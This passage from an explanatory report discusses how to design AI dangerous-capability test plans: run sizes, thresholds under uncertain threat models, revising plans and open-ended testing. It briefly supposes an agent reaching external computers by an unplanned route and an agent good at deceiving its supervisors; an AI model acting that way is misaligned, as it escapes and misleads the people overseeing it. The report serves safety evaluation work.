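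NAAIMES comes closest to giving advice on the order of tests. It recommends small runs on part of the data to find faults before a full run. It also considers it good practice to preregister, which means agreeing on objectives and methods before collecting data. Small first runs would suit all three plans, as long as testers leave them out of the results.

### Are threat models too uncertain to dictate a plan?

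A sceptic could accept the arithmetic but object that its inputs are guesses. The insider plan's 40% threshold for each part depends on assuming that a developer succeeds at it 25% of the time. If the true figure is 15%, the threshold should be 67%, and if it is 30%, the threshold should be 33%. Experts could easily disagree by that much, as SaferAI's did over its risk models. The list of scenarios is also uncertain, as Irregular concedes. If a precise plan covers the wrong scenario, it could be worse than a rough plan that covers many.

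The first half of the objection applies more to the numbers than to the structure. Whether the developer's own rate is 15% or 30%, the developer can supply part of the attack, so the plan needs separate tests. The agent plan needs a chain because no person takes part, which testers can know without estimating anything. Testers can also report the success rates for the chain and for each part, along with the verdict. Anyone with a different view of developers' abilities can then recalculate the thresholds without running another test, though a threshold near the measured rate may need more runs.

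This defence has limits, because the office worker and the security engineer need opposite plans and a mistake about who the attacker is would be serious. If the decision maker can't say which of the three employees to worry about, the developer's plan is a reasonable compromise because it measures both the chain and the parts, but it is less precise than the plan for either of the other two.

Irregular and Gekker and colleagues recommend that designers refine their threat models while they develop the test suite. This works well when a test exposes a mistake in the scenario. For example, if an agent reaches external computers by a route nobody planned for, testers can add that route to the next plan.

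Revising a test plan also creates two problems. Testers who change a threshold after seeing the results can talk themselves into clearing a dangerous system. They can reduce this risk by applying a looser threshold only to new runs, while acting at once on any evidence of greater danger. The second problem, which is harder to avoid, is that a plan with no test for a certain danger will rarely produce a result that alerts testers to it, so they are unlikely to notice that the plan needs revising.

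Broad tests that aren't tied to a scenario help find dangers that the scenarios miss. The EU code requires open-ended testing for this reason, and Gekker and colleagues recommend varied coverage to guard against surprisingly uneven progress in AI capabilities. These tests need not weaken the scenario tests much. If testers used 20 of the agent plan's 149 chained runs for open-ended exploration, the lowest success rate that the remaining runs could exclude would rise only from 2% to 2.3%. If a dangerous behaviour appeared in 10% of open-ended runs, 20 runs would have an 88% chance of producing it at least once. If it appeared in 2% of runs, the chance would be only 33%. Testers would still have to recognise the behaviour as dangerous.

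Broad tests have no threshold, so they are a poor replacement for test plans based on risk scenarios. If broad testing reveals that an agent is unexpectedly good at deceiving its supervisors, that result alone doesn't show whether the agent should run unattended. Testers still have to work out what harm the skill could cause, how skilled the agent would have to be to cause it, and which other capabilities it would need. They then have a new risk scenario, which the next plan can include a test for.
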